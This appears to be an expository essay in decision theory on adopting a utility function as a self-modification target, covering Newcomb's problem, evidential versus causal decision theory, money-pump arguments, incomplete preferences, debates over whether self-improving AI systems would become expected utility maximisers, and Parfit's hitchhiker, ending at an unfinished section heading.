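# Making a utility function one's target: prediction, commitment and self-binding

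## Utility functions, targets and Newcomb's problem

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, and the probability-weighted average of those numbers ranks an agent's options. Economists use such functions to model how buyers and firms behave, and philosophers use them to work out how a rational person would choose. An agent can also adopt a utility function as a target, meaning that it tries to make its own future choices maximise that function, whether or not its current choices do. Someone who gives up gambling because it keeps wrecking his savings plan is doing this loosely, while a program that rewrote its own code to pursue one quantity more consistently would be doing it strictly.

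Both are cases of self-modification, a lasting change that an agent makes to its own goal, decision rule or dispositions. A decision rule is the procedure that turns beliefs and a utility function into a choice. A disposition is a settled tendency to choose a certain way in a certain kind of situation. Philosophers of rational choice ask whether an agent has good reason to change any of these, and the question becomes much harder when other people can predict what the agent will do.

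### From a goal to a utility function

If a doctoral student's goal is to finish her thesis, that goal divides possible futures only into those with a finished thesis and those without. A brilliant thesis counts the same as a barely adequate one, and so does a thesis that ruined her health.

Researchers in AI planning, the field that builds programs to find sequences of actions leading to a stated condition, ran into this limit decades ago. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, argued that goals alone are an insufficient basis for choosing actions, although they granted that utilities lack many of the computational advantages of goals. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, warned that strict goal satisfaction can be too restrictive a measure of good behaviour. The goals people state for themselves raise the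 same problem. Doyle and Thomason (1999), in *Background to Qualitative Decision Theory*, imagine a man, Aethelred, who tells a planning expert that he wants to retire at 60. His goal reflects a mix of beliefs and preferences, including a growing unease about his health, and a good adviser will be willing to challenge it as well as plan for it.

Suppose the student has three plans. She can write on a safe topic at normal hours, write on an ambitious topic at normal hours, or write on the safe topic and work every night and weekend.

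| Plan | Outcomes and their probabilities | Chance of finishing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe topic, normal hours | 90% adequate thesis, good health; 10% no thesis, good health | 90% | 0.76 |
| Ambitious topic, normal hours | 50% excellent thesis, good health; 50% no thesis, good health | 50% | 0.70 |
| Safe topic, nights and weekends | 98% adequate thesis, ruined health; 2% no thesis, ruined health | 98% | 0.49 |

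If finishing the thesis is all that counts, she should work nights and weekends. To reach any other answer, she needs two things the goal lacks: a measure of how much of the thesis she would give up for how much health, and a way to value gambles, since none of the plans guarantees anything.

A single procedure supplies both. It assigns 0 to the worst outcome (no thesis, ruined health) and 1 to the best (excellent thesis, good health). For every outcome in between, it finds the gamble between best and worst that she would accept as an even swap, and assigns the outcome that gamble's probability of the best. If she is indifferent between an adequate thesis in good health and an 80% chance of the best outcome with a 20% chance of the worst, then the adequate thesis in good health gets 0.8. Suppose the same method gives 0.5 to an adequate thesis with ruined health and 0.4 to no thesis with good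 health.

The expected utility of an act A is then the sum, over all the states S₁, S₂ and so on that the world might be in, of

EU(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ if A) × U(A & Sᵢ)

where P is a probability and U a utility. For the safe topic at normal hours this gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76, which is the best of the three. The answer depends on her values as well as on the odds. If she decided that failing in good health was worth 0.7 instead of 0.4, the ambitious topic would come out ahead, at 0.85 against 0.79, with her chance of finishing under each plan exactly what it was before.

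In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet four conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks gambles exactly as the agent does. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles, its preferences must not run in circles, no outcome can be infinitely better or worse than another, and mixing the same third gamble into two others must not change their order. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit, and the theorem does not require the agent to compute it or know that it exists.

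### Describing, judging and aiming

Many decision theorists treat a utility function only as an observer's description of what an agent does. The blog essay *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, which discusses the philosopher L. A. Paul's challenge to decision theory, explains that on this view an agent's degrees of belief and utilities are whatever numbers combine to rank its acts in the order it already prefers them. The only advice anyone can then draw from decision theory is to keep those preferences consistent, and the question of where they should come from is left open. The essay contrasts this with a more ambitious view, on which a person can form a preference by weighing how much she values each outcome against how likely she thinks it is, and can give that weighing as her reason. The student with her table of plans is reasoning in this second way.

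A utility function can also serve as a standard for judging choices, whether the judge is the agent or someone else. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define a utility function over histories of the world and score an agent by the utility of the history its actions produce. If the designer is unsure which environment the agent will face, the score is the average utility across the possible environments, weighted by their probabilities. They treat the function as external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and an agent can represent it explicitly but doesn't have to. For example, an engineer can score a thermostat on fuel cost even though nothing inside it represents fuel cost.

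People hold each other to such standards too. In the online discussion *Against utility functions*, one contributor proposed keeping the term "utility function" for computer programs and using "good" and "better" for humans. Another replied that decision theory is meant as an ideal for human rationality, and that nobody can talk about expected utility without talking about utility functions. That is a reason to judge people by a utility function whether or not anyone has ever behaved like an expected utility maximiser.

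An agent that treats its utility function as a target adopts it as its own standard and tries to change itself to meet it. Suppose the student has concluded that working on the safe topic at normal hours is best for her, but notices that she is still in the office at midnight. If she asks a colleague to throw her out at six every evening, or gradually trains herself to stop then, she is treating her utility function as a target. This commits her to some work, whereas a judge can score her without wanting her to change.

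Decision theorists draw a related distinction between normative models of how an ideal agent would choose, descriptive models of how real agents do choose, and prescriptive models of how real agents can choose better. Suppose the student has spent two years on a chapter that no longer fits her thesis. On the normative model the two years are irrelevant, because she cannot get them back. On a good descriptive model she will probably keep the chapter anyway, since people regularly count past effort as a reason to go on, which psychologists call the sunk cost fallacy. A prescriptive model might include a little training in economics, since there is evidence that this makes people less prone to the error. Someone who adopts a target needs all three kinds of model, because the normative model gives her a standard, but she cannot close the gap between that standard and her behaviour without an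 accurate idea of how she behaves.

### The wrapper argument

Discussing the adoption of a utility function would be rather pointless if every agent already maximised one, and there is a short argument that every agent does.

It came up in a discussion of Kaj Sotala's *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* (2010). Sotala accepted that an enormously complicated utility function could in principle model a person's preferences, but doubted that this was a useful way to think about people. A commenter, Tim Tyler, replied that the function need not be complicated and gave the following recipe.

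1. Take any model M that turns the agent's sensory inputs into its actions.
2. At each moment, list the actions open to the agent.
3. Give utility 1 to the action that M produces and utility 0 to every other action.
4. Perform the action with the highest utility.

The resulting machine behaves exactly as M does while maximising utility at every step, and it is only slightly more complicated than M. The construction works for any agent that a computer could simulate, and it applies equally well to a thermostat or a falling rock.

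Other commenters were unimpressed. One objected that utilities belong to outcomes, whereas Tyler had attached them to acts, and an act rarely determines its outcome. The distinction matters because a utility function is informative only if the same outcome keeps the same number from one choice to the next. Suppose the student picks the safe topic over the ambitious one, the ambitious topic over nights and weekends, and nights and weekends over the safe topic at normal hours. No three numbers, one for each plan, can reproduce that pattern. The wrapper can, but only because it drops the requirement that numbers stay fixed and assigns new ones at every choice, so the same plan can be worth 1 on Monday and 0 on Wednesday.

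A second objection was that an observer has to know what the agent will do before she can assign the utilities. She gets all her predictions from M and adds the 1s and 0s afterwards, so deleting them would not make her predictions any worse.

Tyler argued that a common format lets people prove general theorems and compare agents of very different construction, such as a human and a machine. Sotala asked for a case in which the translation had helped, and the reply only restated that the framework was general. This is a weak defence, because someone who compares two wrapped agents is comparing the models inside the wrappers, and could do so directly. The most important point in the exchange was Tyler's concession that his construction does not refute a person who says that humans fail to maximise *expected* utility. Expected utility needs values for outcomes and, separately, probabilities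 of reaching them, and the wrapper has neither.

So "every agent maximises a utility function" is true on the wrapper's terms, but empty, because no behaviour could count against it. The claim has content, and might be false, only if we fix the outcomes and their numbers before looking at the choice. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) mentions a version with content, which it traces to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this version, any sufficiently optimised agent can be represented as an expected utility maximiser, because other agents expose themselves to sure losses and optimisation will weed them out. Whether agents without a utility function really are exploitable in this way is a large, separate question.

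None of this applies to a utility function used as a target, because an agent can miss a target. Suppose the student adopts the utilities behind her table as her target and then signs up for nights and weekends anyway. The wrapper function assigns her choice a 1, as it would any choice. By her target, she chose an option worth 0.49 when one worth 0.76 was available, and that shortfall gives her a reason to change something. The wrapper function would be useless as a target because she would hit it whatever she did.

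It remains unclear whether a target with real content is worth the trouble of formulating. Tyler reported that he had found it enlightening to think of himself as a utility maximiser. Sotala thought utility functions were a poor tool for clarifying one's goals. He said that he had learned more about his own goals from other methods, and saw no point in translating the results into utilities. Their disagreement is substantive, but two people's impressions are weak evidence for either view.

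### Newcomb's problem

Nobody was predicting the student's choice, so her results depended only on what she chose and on luck, which had nothing to do with what sort of person she was. When someone does predict a choice, the results can also depend on what sort of person is choosing. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

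An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except what the forecast was.

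| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two familiar principles now conflict. In each column of the table, two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing, so it does better whatever the predictor did. An act that does better in every state dominates its rivals, and it seems obvious that a rational agent should take a dominant act. But nearly everyone who one-boxes gets $1,000,000, while nearly everyone who two-boxes gets $1,000.

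The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows with an example how dominance reasoning can fail. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so she should not study. The reasoning fails because studying changes her chance of passing. In Newcomb's problem, however, the prediction has already been made, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box. The dispute is about whether that makes the dominance argument sound.

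### Two readings of one formula

The formula for expected utility uses "P(Sᵢ if A)", the probability of state Sᵢ if the agent performs act A, without defining "if". Evidential and causal decision theory define it differently.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that says to choose the act that has the highest expected utility conditional on its being chosen. It reads "if" as ordinary conditional probability:

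EU(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × U(A & Sᵢ)

Here P(Sᵢ | A) is the probability of the state given the act, which equals P(Sᵢ & A) divided by P(A). It measures how strongly the act is evidence for the state, whether or not the act helps cause it.

Let p be the predictor's accuracy, the same for people who one-box and people who two-box, and let one dollar be worth one unit of utility. Given that the agent one-boxes, the million is there with probability p. Given that the agent two-boxes, the million is there only if the predictor made a mistake, which has probability 1 − p. So

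EU(one-box) = 1,000,000p

EU(two-box) = 1,001,000(1 − p) + 1,000p = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

EDT favors one-boxing when 2,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000, or when the predictor's accuracy p exceeds 0.5005. A predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is therefore enough. At 90% accuracy, the expected payoff is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. The threshold is low because the million is so large compared with the thousand. In general, it equals one half plus the ratio of the small prize to twice the large one.

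Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that says to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. One of its founders, Robert Stalnaker, proposed in a letter of 1972 to replace the conditional probability with the probability of a conditional sentence, "if the agent were to do A, then S would obtain":

EU(A) = Σ P(A > Sᵢ) × U(A & Sᵢ)

where A > Sᵢ stands for that sentence. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea and made it public in 1978. David Lewis got the same result in Newcomb's problem by a different route in 1981. He built the causal facts into the states themselves. A state K in his version is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend on what it does now, and the probabilities of these hypotheses do not vary with the act:

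EU(A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) × U(A & Kᵢ)

Let q be the agent's probability that the million is already in the opaque box. Since neither act has any influence on the contents, the same q goes into both lines:

EU(one-box) = 1,000,000q

EU(two-box) = 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Two-boxing is ahead by exactly $1,000 for every value of q. The predictor's accuracy, p, does not appear in the comparison, though it can affect q. An agent that is sure it will two-box, and knows the predictor is right 99% of the time, should put q at 0.01. One-boxing is then worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so the gap is still $1,000. The verdict is the same with a perfect predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on the causal theorist's view, an agent that one-boxes and finds the million would still have done better by taking both boxes.

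The case for reading "if" causally can be made without Newcomb's problem. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but nobody would pay for a first head in order to bring about a second. An act that is evidence of a good outcome usually also helps to cause it, as studying helps a student pass an exam, and then evidential and causal decision theory agree. They can disagree when an act is a sign of something good that it does not help to produce. Gibbard and Harper called the evidential quantity "value", which measures how welcome the news of an act would be, and the causal one "utility", which measures how well the act serves the agent's ends.

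Such separations do not require a predictor with extraordinary powers. In medical versions of the problem, a single underlying condition causes both an illness and a harmless, pleasant habit. The habit is then evidence of the illness, but giving it up would not cure anyone. Another version uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two isolated people does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated than if neither did. Suppose the two are psychological twins who know that they think alike. Their similarity replaces the predictor, because each twin's cooperation is strong evidence that the other is cooperating but has no effect on what the other does. Cooperating therefore has a higher expected utility than not cooperating if it is calculated with conditional probabilities, but a lower one if it is calculated with causal probabilities.

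The predictor and the twin both respond to something about the agent that was there before the choice. In Newcomb's problem this could be the agent's disposition. Suppose the predictor inspects dispositions, gets them right 99% of the time and fills the box accordingly. An agent with a settled disposition to one-box before the inspection can then expect $990,000, and an agent disposed to two-box can expect $11,000. EDT gives the same figures for the acts, but here the link is causal, because the disposition influences what goes into the box. A causal decision theorist who hears of the inspection a week ahead can therefore agree that a disposition to one-box is worth cultivating. Many still hold that the act of one-boxing is irrational, and philosophers continue to argue over this combination of views.

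In Newcomb's problem, the agent's payoff depends on what kind of agent it is as well as on what it does. This is awkward for an agent with a target, because the same utility function, over the same sums of money, can rank two-boxing highest among acts and a disposition to one-box highest among dispositions. An agent deciding how to remake itself has to know which ranking to follow.

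## The argument that agents without a utility function can be exploited

An agent has to choose between decision rules only if it has some reason to hold itself to a utility function. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* points out that the academic popularity of expected utility doesn't make it the best way to decide in every circumstance. The most general argument for expected utility is that an agent whose preferences fit no utility function will accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off, which philosophers call a money pump.

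Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay $1 to trade any of these options for one it prefers. It starts with A, and a trader makes it three offers in turn.

| Trade | Agent now holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | $0 |
| Swap A for C | C | $1 |
| Swap C for B | B | $2 |
| Swap B for A | A | $3 |

The agent is back where it began, $3 poorer, and the trader can start again.

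People can arrive at such preferences naturally. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. She prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each better title is worth $500 to her. But she prefers assistant to full, because $1,000 is too much to give up for a title. Her dean takes a $20 bribe each time she switches to a contract she prefers, so after three switches she has her first contract back and has lost $60.

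It takes four premises to get from here to a reason for adopting a utility function:

1. If no utility function fits an agent's preferences, some series of trades leads from those preferences to a sure loss.
2. The agent would go through with the trades.
3. The loss is bad by the agent's own lights.
4. The right remedy is to become an expected utility maximiser.

### Which preferences a trader can pump

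Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions are called completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two gambles. Transitivity requires that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z, which rules out more than circular preferences. Continuity rules out infinitely good or bad outcomes. Independence requires that mixing a third gamble equally into two others doesn't change which of them the agent prefers. An agent that violates any one of the four has no utility function in their sense, so the first premise needs a money pump for each.

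The academic's pump does not even cover every violation of transitivity. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that it works only against cycles of strict preference. An agent who prefers A to B but is indifferent between B and C and between C and A also violates transitivity, but has no reason to make two of the three swaps. Gustafsson extended the argument to such cases in 2010 by replacing the three options with lotteries.

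There is also a money-pump argument for the independence axiom. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers a coin toss between B and Z to one between A and Z. It holds a ticket that gives it A on heads and Z on tails.

- Before the toss, a trader charges it $1 to change the prize on heads from A to B.
- If the coin lands tails, the agent gets Z, as it would have anyway, and is $1 poorer.
- If the coin lands heads, the agent has B, and pays another $1 to swap B for A.

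Either way it ends up with exactly what its first ticket would have given it, less $1 or $2.

Gustafsson concedes that he has only something close to a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid a 1% chance of some dreadful outcome, and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of it. That looks odd, but each payment reduces the agent's risk, so the agent suffers no sure loss.

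Writers on AI often cite "coherence theorems" as proof of the first premise. *Math for AI safety*, a 2026 survey, still offers these theorems as one reason for modelling agents as utility maximisers, with von Neumann and Morgenstern's as the classic example. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley reports that none of the cited theorems connects the lack of a utility function with a sure loss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects four conditions on preferences with a utility function and does not involve losses. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, from sets of bets, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it connects avoiding dominated policies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

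The money pump arguments rest on assumptions that someone can deny. The most important is that the agent's preferences are complete. Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume this, so rejecting completeness also weakens the case for those three conditions.

### Seeing the trades coming

A trader who knows more than his customer can cheat the customer even if the customer is perfectly rational. A money pump therefore shows that an agent's preferences are irrational only if the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance, and an agent that knows the series can reason backwards from the last offer.

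The agent makes only the first of the three swaps in the table. It would pay to turn B into A at the last swap, so accepting the second would leave it with A and $3 less. It would rather keep C, having paid $1, so it will refuse the second swap. Accepting the first therefore means getting C for $1, which it prefers to keeping A.

A trader can get around this defence by rearranging the offers. In Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump, the agent again starts with A, and the trading ends as soon as the agent accepts an offer.

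| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | It keeps A and pays $1 | It gets the second offer |
| Second | It swaps A for B | It gets the third offer |
| Third | It swaps A for C | It keeps A and pays nothing |

The agent reasons backwards as before. It would accept the third offer, because it prefers C to A. So at the second offer it is choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first offer it is choosing between B and A less $1, so it pays the dollar. It could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. The trader is in effect selling the agent protection from its own later choices, and in a longer version the price goes above $1,000,000.

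*A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* points out that earlier money pumps against agents with foresight worked only if the agent kept trusting its own future rationality, even at points it could reach only by acting irrationally. The upfront version avoids this weakness because backward reasoning at each offer recommends a choice that ends the trading.

The agent can still avoid exploitation by resolving at the start to refuse all three offers, and then doing so. This is hard at the third offer, where it has to turn down C although it prefers C to A and nothing else is at stake. Decision theorists call sticking to such a plan resolute choice. Gustafsson excludes it with a principle he calls decision-tree separability, on which what is rational at a given point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*,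 lists philosophers and economists who reject assumptions behind such money pumps, namely backward induction, independence or transitivity, though he does not press their objections himself. So the second premise is true of an agent that decides each case afresh, but not of one that can make a plan and keep to it.

### Whether the agent has lost anything

The agent ends up with A and $3 less, when it would rather have A and the $3. Whether it has lost by its own standard depends on how we describe the outcomes. A woman who pays $3 for a carousel ride also ends up where she started and $3 poorer, but nobody has exploited her, because she wanted the ride.

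Gustafsson discusses a version of this defence that goes further. The agent might prefer A to B, but prefer B to "A, less a dollar, when I could have kept A for free". It would then turn down the upfront offer, and its preferences over these finely described outcomes need not be cyclic. This description is sometimes right, since people do mind being taken for fools. But if any difference can count as a difference in the outcome, no series of choices could be incoherent, and the claim that agents should maximise utility becomes as empty as Tyler's wrapper. The third premise therefore needs some prior account of what the agent cares about.

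Gustafsson treats the loss as a symptom of a fault in the structure of the preferences, so the academic would be irrational even if she never met a corrupt dean. That may well be right as an account of rationality. But someone deciding whether to change her preferences also wants to know how much she will actually lose because of the fault, not just how much she could lose.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

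The fourth premise is the weakest. An agent can lack a utility function without having cyclic preferences, because it may have no view about some pairs of options.

Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, where the agent prefers neither. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to either option would make it prefer that option, as it would with two pots of $10. But the agent may still have no preference after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it as a tie, because the album would need the same number as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar, and the agent prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone.

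A trader might offer the agent the album in exchange for its egg. The agent doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so it may accept. The trader then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. The agent doesn't prefer keeping the album to making this trade either, so it may accept again. It then has the egg it started with and one dollar less.

The agent's preferences allow both swaps but don't require them. Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the agent from making both, under which it never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that gave up the egg for the album would then refuse to trade the album for the egg less a dollar.

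He also proves that following the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers. Suppose the agent turned down X to reach a choice between Y and Z, and the rule now forbids Y because Y is worse than X. The agent has to take Z, which goes against its preferences only if Z is worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Both options would be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this would not have turned down X.

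The academic with her cycle could follow the same rule, and it would protect her even from the upfront pump. After refusing to pay for A, she would refuse B, because she would rather pay for A than have B. She would then refuse C, because she likes it less than B, and so keep A without paying. However, she has to turn down C even though she prefers it to A. Following the rule therefore requires an agent with a cycle to override a preference, whereas an agent with gaps can follow it without doing so.

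An agent following the rule reliably picks the album over the egg minus a dollar, but only because it once turned down the egg. Without that history, it could have picked either. Its reliable choice therefore doesn't show that it effectively has complete preferences, as one might argue. A utility function that reproduced its behaviour would have to assign numbers to histories of trading, whereas the target was supposed to be a function of what the agent cares about.

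### The committee and the contract

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, describes how an agent without a utility function might work internally. His example is a committee that chooses pizza and changes its order only by unanimous consent. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. The committee will move from plain cheese to either topping, and from either topping to both, but never from one topping to the other. Each member has a utility function, but the committee as a whole does not. Even so, no trader can exploit it through a cycle of trades, because every change must leave each member at least as well off. Wentworth argues that a suitable committee can represent any preferences without cycles, and suggests that human behaviour might look more like a committee's than a single maximiser's.

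Four years later he changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he wrote with a colleague, gives two members, David and John, the following utilities.

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza and are offered other pizzas at random. John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so before any offers arrive they sign a contract in which John agrees to accept the first swap and David the second. If both swaps happen, each gains one unit. The contract also gives the committee a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

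If one kind of offer is much more common than the other, these promises could leave one member worse off. The members can prevent this by making each promise binding only with a certain probability, and choosing the two probabilities so that the expected amount of anchovy stays the same. The net effect is less mushroom and more pepperoni. Wentworth concluded that an agent with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them by making commitments or modifying itself.

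This is the best argument in the debate for adopting a target, because the agent would gain by its present preferences. But it works only if the members judge each offer as if it were the last, yet consider later offers when they sign a contract. If they could also look ahead while trading, they could accept anchovy as a step towards pepperoni without ranking the toppings once and for all. Wentworth acknowledges this mismatch and replies that it fits cases where a designer, or evolution, shapes the preferences of an agent that will not look ahead itself. It would also fit a person who plans carefully on Sunday and decides on impulse for the rest of the week. Even then, the members need similar beliefs about which offers will come, because if pepperoni is never offered, John has given up his mushrooms for anchovy and got nothing in return.

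Recent work has mostly been favorable to incomplete preferences. Philosophers use arguments like the egg-plus-a-dollar test to detect gaps in an agent's preferences, and some have taken these arguments to show that gaps are a problem for rational choice. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out the exact conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. They conclude that the arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and arguably reveal one only if the agent's ranking is complete. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. It represents an incomplete ranking by a family of utility functions, which is equivalent to the committee described earlier but with possibly infinitely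 many members.

### Whether a self-improving system would make itself rational

In papers of 2007 and 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro used the money pump argument to predict that a system able to improve itself would remove its vulnerabilities to exploitation, and so make itself an expected utility maximiser. He presented this as a new derivation of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that assumes the absence of vulnerabilities instead of their axioms.

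Thornley finds two gaps in the derivation. Omohundro infers a complete ranking from the absence of cycles, which the pizza committee example shows to be a mistake, and he leaves out continuity. A system could remove every cycle from its preferences, which is all the classic money pump gives it reason to do, and still lack a utility function.

In *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, according to Riley Harris's summary, the philosopher Adam Bales rejects all three claims needed to predict AI behaviour from the exploitation argument: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding it means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what an expected utility maximiser will do. He concedes more of the second claim than Thornley does, accepting that there are money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, and objecting only that nobody has found one for continuity. He objects to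 the third because any behaviour fits some utility function, as Tyler's wrapper illustrates, so a prediction needs evidence about which one the system has.

His discussion of the first claim bears most directly on self-modification, because he treats immunity from money pumps as a benefit that an agent must give something up to get. That benefit is smaller than it looks, because to pump an agent, someone has to know about its odd preferences, want to exploit them and control the goods in question. Such a person usually has simpler methods, such as fraud, threats or better information, which work just as well against an expected utility maximiser.

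Maximising expected utility over a detailed picture of the world is computationally intractable, and the agent could have put the effort into something else, such as learning how the stock market works. Bales also notes that successful institutions tolerate cyclic preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then a company board of these three, deciding by majority vote, has the same cycle as the academic. Companies under fierce competition still use majority votes.

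He concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity probably outweigh the benefits. Pressure to be competent should still push advanced systems some way towards expected utility maximisation, especially in situations they often face and where others are likely to exploit them. The evidence from boards is only suggestive, as he admits, since a board can't rewrite its members. But his way of weighing the drawbacks seems right for any agent considering changing itself, and Omohundro's argument leaves them out.

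### What an incoherent person has reason to repair

Suppose the academic notices that her three preferences are circular. If her dean often reopens contracts, she has a good reason to give up at least one of these preferences. Even if he doesn't, she has learned that she has been weighing money against titles inconsistently.

The argument does not settle which preference she should give up. She might decide that $500 is worth more to her than the step from assistant to associate professor. Her ranking is then assistant, full, associate, and the dean can sell her only one change of contract. Or she might decide that she had been too impressed by the $1,000, and put the full professorship first. Bales points out that such repairs are awkward, because if she trains herself to prefer full to assistant, her later self will pay for a change that is worse by her present preferences. Every consistent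 ranking protects her from the pump equally well, so she has to choose one by thinking about salaries and titles.

Once the academic has repaired her ranking of the three contracts, she is still a long way from a utility function. Her ranking fits utilities of 3, 2 and 0 as well as 100, 2 and 0, but she should risk her second choice for an even chance of the first or the third only if the second set is right. She also hasn't compared any of the contracts with more time for her children or a job in another country. Avoiding exploitation doesn't determine what her target should contain either, because a person who cared only about collecting stamps could have perfectly coherent preferences.

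Trying to fill every gap in one's preferences may do harm. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the usual way of collecting data on human preferences, which requires people to pick one of two options and doesn't let them answer that the two are incomparable. A fully rational person can look irrational under that requirement. The standard procedure for building a utility function also forces comparisons, because the agent must name the exact gamble she would accept as an even swap for each outcome. If there is no such gamble for her, she will have to make one up. The resulting function will precisely rank options that she had no view about, and if she has adopted it as her target, she will be training herself to follow that ranking.

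## Whether the best disposition makes its acts rational

An agent with a target can train itself to choose differently, and sometimes the training pays even though the choices it leads to do not. In Newcomb's problem, someone disposed to one-box can expect far more money than someone disposed to two-box, yet anyone who one-boxes leaves $1,000 behind. Some philosophers have tried to remove this conflict by arguing from the disposition to the act:

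1. In a certain kind of situation, an agent does better if it is disposed to do X than if it has any other disposition.
2. It is therefore rational for the agent to acquire the disposition to do X.
3. It is therefore rational for the agent to do X when the situation arises.

Almost everyone accepts the step from 1 to 2, provided the agent has a chance to acquire the disposition in time. The dispute is about the step from 2 to 3.

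### Parfit's hitchhiker

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A woman's car breaks down in a desert. The only other driver around is a stranger, who will take her to town if he believes she will pay him when they arrive. She has no money with her, and he is good at telling whether people mean their promises.

Suppose that rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her, that paying costs $1,000, and that the stranger reads her intentions correctly with probability p.

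| Her disposition | Stranger reads her correctly | Stranger misreads her | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| To pay | Rescue, less $1,000: $999,000 | No rescue: $0 | 999,000p |
| Not to pay | No rescue: $0 | Free rescue: $1,000,000 | 1,000,000(1 − p) |

The disposition to pay does better when 999,000p > 1,000,000(1 − p), or when p exceeds about 0.50025. If the stranger is right 90% of the time (p = 0.9), the disposition to pay is worth $899,100 to her, compared with $100,000 for the disposition not to pay.

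Once she is in town, paying leaves her with $999,000 and not paying leaves her with $1,000,000. The stranger's accuracy no longer matters, because he has already driven her there. Under CDT, she should keep her money. The same is true under EDT, even though EDT implies one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because she already knows she is safe and her choice can't give her any further evidence about it. But if she is disposed to follow either theory, and the stranger can tell, he will leave her in the desert.

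In *Rationality and Success*, Greene (2013) calls such cases "open Newcomb problems" because arriving in town is like opening the box and finding the million. He argues that being reliably predictable is enough to get an agent into this kind of trouble.

The driver doesn't have to be a mind-reader to predict whether the hitchhiker will pay. In the discussion under Chappell's blog post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, one commenter asked another to say what he would do if he were the hitchhiker and the driver had internet access. If he said he would refuse to pay, the driver could look up his answer and leave him in the desert. If he said he would pay while planning not to, he would be lying to everyone in the discussion. The second commenter replied that he would want to pay someone who had saved his life, and that ordinary concern for his reputation would supply any further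 motive he needed. This is a fair point about real hitchhikers, but it changes the example. The hitchhiker has a problem only if she doesn't care about gratitude or reputation, or if paying still leaves her $1,000 worse off after she has taken them into account.

### Transparent boxes

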